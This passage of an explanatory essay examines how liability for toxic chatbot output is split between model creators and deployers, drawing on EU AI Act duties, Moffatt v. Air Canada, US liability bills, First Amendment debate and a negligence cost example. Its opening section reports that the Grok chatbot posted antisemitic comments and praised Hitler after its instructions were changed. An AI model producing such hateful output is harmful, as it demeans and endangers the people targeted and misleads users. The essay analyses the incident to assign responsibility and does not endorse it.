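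The Grok incident of July 2025 is harder to assign to one layer, although one company, xAI, built the model and ran the chatbot on the social network X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

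xAI blamed a separate change, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that an update to code upstream of the chatbot had unexpectedly brought back old instructions. These affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, and they stayed live for 16 hours. In the apology quoted in NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

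If that is right, xAI failed in its role as deployer, because the deployer controls the instructions. The checks on Grok's output were also inadequate. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that on July 8 the company wrote that it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts "since being made aware of the content". A public account that posts automatically needed an effective check in place before the update, whatever its instructions.

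The model may have contributed too. On July 12 Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem by changing the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the post. Musk was describing a general difficulty in balancing Grok's behaviour, so the post isn't direct evidence about the July 7 update, but it casts some doubt on the claim that the model had nothing to do with it. Czopek also concluded that Grok's training probably played a part.

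A tester could help separate the causes by giving the old instructions to Grok's model and several others, then sending them all the same posts. If only Grok's model praised Hitler, its training would be partly at fault, but if most of them did, the instructions would be the main cause. The evidence so far strongly implicates the instructions and the weak output check, but only suggests that the model contributed.

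### What contracts require

Contracts already divide some of the responsibility. A company that buys access to a model accepts the creator's usage policy, which typically forbids uses such as generating harassment, and the creator can cut off customers that break it. These policies mainly restrict what customers do with the model and usually don't promise that its output will be polite, so they are little help to a company that follows the rules but finds that its assistant is rude to users.

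Some creators also set rules for how far a deployer can change a model's behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls businesses that build on Claude "operators". Operators accept responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms and can loosen or tighten many of the model's defaults. But Claude should ignore an operator's instruction to demean users in ways they wouldn't want. A comedy app could therefore have Claude insult people who ask for it, but a shop couldn't have it mock customers who return products. This is a good division in principle, though the model may not always follow it.

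### Provider and deployer duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act separates a model from the system built on it. A company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market is the model's provider. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, if another company builds that model into its own product, the first company keeps the duties for the model and the second takes on those for the system. The exception is when the first company has explicitly excluded the European market. A company that uses the model there anyway could then take on the model duties itself.

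According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the EU AI Act requires model providers to keep their documentation up to date and give information to downstream providers, such as a shop that builds its own assistant. This information includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, input and output formats, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. These details would help the shop decide what to test. A rate of toxic replies and results by language would be more useful, but the Act's list doesn't include them.

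The provider of an ordinary chatbot has only light duties under the Act, since the postponed high-risk rules don't cover such chatbots. It must let people know that they are talking to an AI system and mark generated text in a machine-readable form, but neither duty restricts toxic text. Since December 2, 2026, the marking duty has also covered systems that were on the market before August, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

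A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

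A shop would almost never reach that threshold of a third of the creator's computing power. Suppose the creator trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and the shop fine-tunes all of the model's weights on 40,000 conversations of 500 tokens each. Going through them three times makes 60 million tokens. Each token takes roughly the same computing power in both cases, so the shop uses about 0.0004% as much as the creator did. It would need to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third.

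The computing power used to modify a model is a reasonable measure of whether the result is substantially different, but a bad measure of whether it is ruder. Fine-tuning on a few thousand toxic conversations can undo much of a chatbot's safety training. A shop that did this could therefore cause most of its assistant's toxicity without taking on any of the model provider's duties. The shop would still be responsible for its own system, but European law requires little of that system regarding rudeness.

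### Air Canada and the customer's claim

The customer usually has no contract with the model's creator and may not know who it is. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the deployer responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel.

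Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal read this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt, the customer, should have checked another page, since he had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

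The case concerned wrong information that cost a customer money, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. A customer whom the assistant insulted would often have no comparable loss and might have no legal claim. Still, the reasoning supports holding the deployer responsible first, because the shop chose the assistant, put its name on it and can speak to the customer. If the model was at fault, the shop can then try to recover the cost from the creator.

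### The dispute in the United States

US politicians disagree about how much of this division of responsibility to put into federal law. The *AI LEAD Act*, a Senate bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, divides the two roles in the most detail. A developer would be liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care in designing the system or warning about its risks. Design includes the choice of training data, testing and fine-tuning. Harm includes emotional distress, but part of the definition requires something "highly offensive to a reasonable person", which many ordinary insults wouldn't be.

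A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer didn't authorise or reasonably anticipate and that alters the system's purpose, function or design. Changes that only reduce a risk don't count. That exception is sensible because a company wouldn't take on more liability by adding an output check.

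However, the bill's deployer rules would apparently not make a shop liable if it used a model as the developer intended but ran no output check and ignored complaints. DPD's update might not count as a substantial modification either. State law could still apply, but the federal rule would put little pressure on the company best placed to notice the problem.

Other proposals would cover deployers more directly. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would give both developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a June draft, would preserve state common-law claims and state laws on deploying and using AI, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators also sought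 a duty of care and power to override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue model developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One of its sponsors calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

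The SAFE AI Act was not law as of early December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even then, it might do little about toxicity, because its sponsors are concerned with the most powerful models and with dangers such as attacks on critical infrastructure. A customer using the shop's assistant may not count as a third party, and a rude sentence may not count as an "action". The White House accord doesn't make up for these limits.

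The case for a duty of care is stronger when users are children. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that chatbot developers and deployers should have to prevent reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, and should show that they took care by testing for those harms and publishing the results. The advocacy group points out that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments. The harms it cites, which include self-harm and sexual conversations, are much more serious than a rude reply, so they justify strict duties for a companion app or the homework tutor, but not necessarily for a shop's chatbot.

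### Free-speech objections

A law that made companies pay for offensive output would face constitutional objections. The First Amendment protects most insults and much hateful speech from government punishment, and since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) it has also limited private lawsuits over speech.

At a September 2026 panel hosted by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued that the rights at stake belong first to users. He said people have a right to use tools for speech and a right to receive information, even from a source that has no rights, such as a long-dead author. He added that developers make expressive choices when they decide whether a model has a sense of humour or how firmly it disagrees with a user.

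Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a narrower view, saying that some of what developers do is expressive but much of it isn't. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed that users have important rights, but noted that First Amendment protection has never been absolute. She also asked who would be liable, since a model's creator, its deployer and the writer of its safety policies are sometimes three different companies.

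The objections are strongest against a law that penalises output merely for being rude or hateful, because the government would be deciding which lawful opinions to punish. They are weaker against liability for true threats or defamation, which the First Amendment protects less or not at all, and probably weaker against a duty to test a product and warn buyers about it. They don't apply when a shop bans insults in its own application or a creator promises civility in a contract. In the United States, contracts may therefore do more than legislation to prevent ordinary toxicity.

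### Reasonable care without a settled practice

A duty of reasonable care is hard to apply when no standard describes what careful companies do. But a court can still find a company negligent when there is no industry custom to follow. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs didn't carry such radios at the time. The court reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful precaution.

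The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula:

$$B < P \times L$$

Here B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent. Courts rarely calculate this exactly, but the comparison is useful.

Suppose an application produces 50,000 replies a day, of which 100 are toxic, and an output check costs $50 a day. If the check catches 80% of the toxic replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it stops 80 toxic replies and 499 acceptable ones. If each wrongful block costs 10 cents, because most customers follow a link instead, the total cost is about $100 a day, or $1.25 for each toxic reply stopped. Running no check would then be hard to defend. If each wrongful block cost $5, because the customer had to phone staff,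 the cost would rise to about $32 for each toxic reply stopped, and a careful company might prefer a higher threshold or a better model.

The same guardrail can be necessary in one application and unreasonable in another. Rather than asking whether a deployer used a particular guardrail, a court or regulator could more usefully ask whether it took the steps that a process standard would require, from writing a policy to testing again after updates. It could ask whether the model's creator tested for foreseeable toxicity and disclosed the weaknesses it found. Records made before an incident are much better evidence of this than explanations written afterwards. A deployer that had considered an output check and rejected it for a sound reason would be in a better position than one that had never thought about it.

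### Open weights, fine-tuning, dual roles and small deployers

The creator of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it. The creator should therefore test more before release, and should list the guardrails that run in its hosted version but don't come with the download, so that deployers know what they need to replace.

Under European law, creators may owe these deployers less information, even though the deployers must supply all their own guardrails. Models under free and open-source licences can be exempt from some provider duties, including the documentation for downstream providers. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk or to those whose creators charge for commercial use. The exemption spares volunteers some paperwork,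 but a creator with enough money to train a large model should publish its toxicity results anyway.

When a fine-tuned model fails, its creator and the company that fine-tuned it may both have contributed. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both may have duties under EU law. Comparing tests from before and after fine-tuning is the best way to divide the blame. If a model gave 2 rude replies to 1,000 test messages when a shop downloaded it and 60 after the shop fine-tuned it, the fine-tuning probably caused nearly all of the increase. Without the earlier test, neither company could show how rude the model was to begin with.

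When one company both creates and deploys a model, it can't blame a supplier for failures, but its teams can still blame each other. The team that trains the model may expect the product team to filter its output, while the product team expects the model not to need filtering. Outsiders also have to rely on the company's account of which part failed, as with Grok. Someone outside both teams should have the authority to delay a release. The European Commission proposed that its AI Office supervise systems whose model and application come from the same provider, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026). The amended AI Act expands the office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

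A small deployer can't inspect a model's training data and may not have the money to hire an expert. It should be able to rely on the creator's specific written statements, such as a false-positive rate in Polish, unless the complaints it receives contradict them. In return, it should run a small test and keep a person available to deal with complaints. It can also choose a narrower application, for example by having the model select from staff-written answers.

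Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could have to pay for the developer's failure if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This would protect the injured person but could put a small deployer in a difficult position. The deployer could seek repayment, but an insolvent developer may have no money. Insolvency is a realistic risk, since the companion-chatbot company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The bill would bar developers from using contracts to escape their own liability, which would help small deployers that can't negotiate with a large supplier. Small deployers could also reasonably pay a little more for a supplier that carries insurance.

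### Who should do what

This division applies when the deployer buys access to a hosted model. With an open-weight model, the deployer is also responsible for the guardrails that a host would otherwise run, and decides when to update.

| Task | Who should do it | Record to keep | Gap if each assumes the other has acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and rewrite training data | Creator | Filters used, and share of text removed by language and group | Nobody checks whether the model recognises slurs or treats some groups' messages as toxic |
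| Train the model to be civil and test it | Creator | Results for each version by category and language, with and without guardrails | A good score in English hides rude replies in Polish |
| Write the toxicity policy | Deployer | Dated policy with examples, exceptions and a named owner | The creator's general categories become the policy, and ordinary rudeness isn't in them |
| Check inputs and outputs | Both | Creator: which checks are on by default. Deployer: settings, thresholds and test results | No check examines the replies |
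| Fine-tune the model | Whoever trains it further | Sources of the data, and the same tests before and after | Safety training weakens, and nobody can show when |
| Test the complete application | Deployer | Test conversations, labels, error rates and versions | The model passes alone but fails with the shop's instructions |
| Manage updates | Both | Creator: notice and list of changes. Deployer: results of the repeated tests | Customers are the first to see the new behaviour |
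| Handle complaints | Both | Deployer: complaints, decisions and apologies. Creator: faults reported by deployers and the fixes | Each shop treats a fault in the model as an isolated mistake |
| Switch the application off | Deployer, or the creator if the fault affects many customers | Who decided, when and why, and the tests passed before restarting | The assistant keeps insulting people while two companies discuss the cause |
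| Compensate the user | Deployer first, with a claim against the creator if the model was at fault | Contract terms, the conversation, and evidence of which layer failed | The user gets two referrals and no answer |
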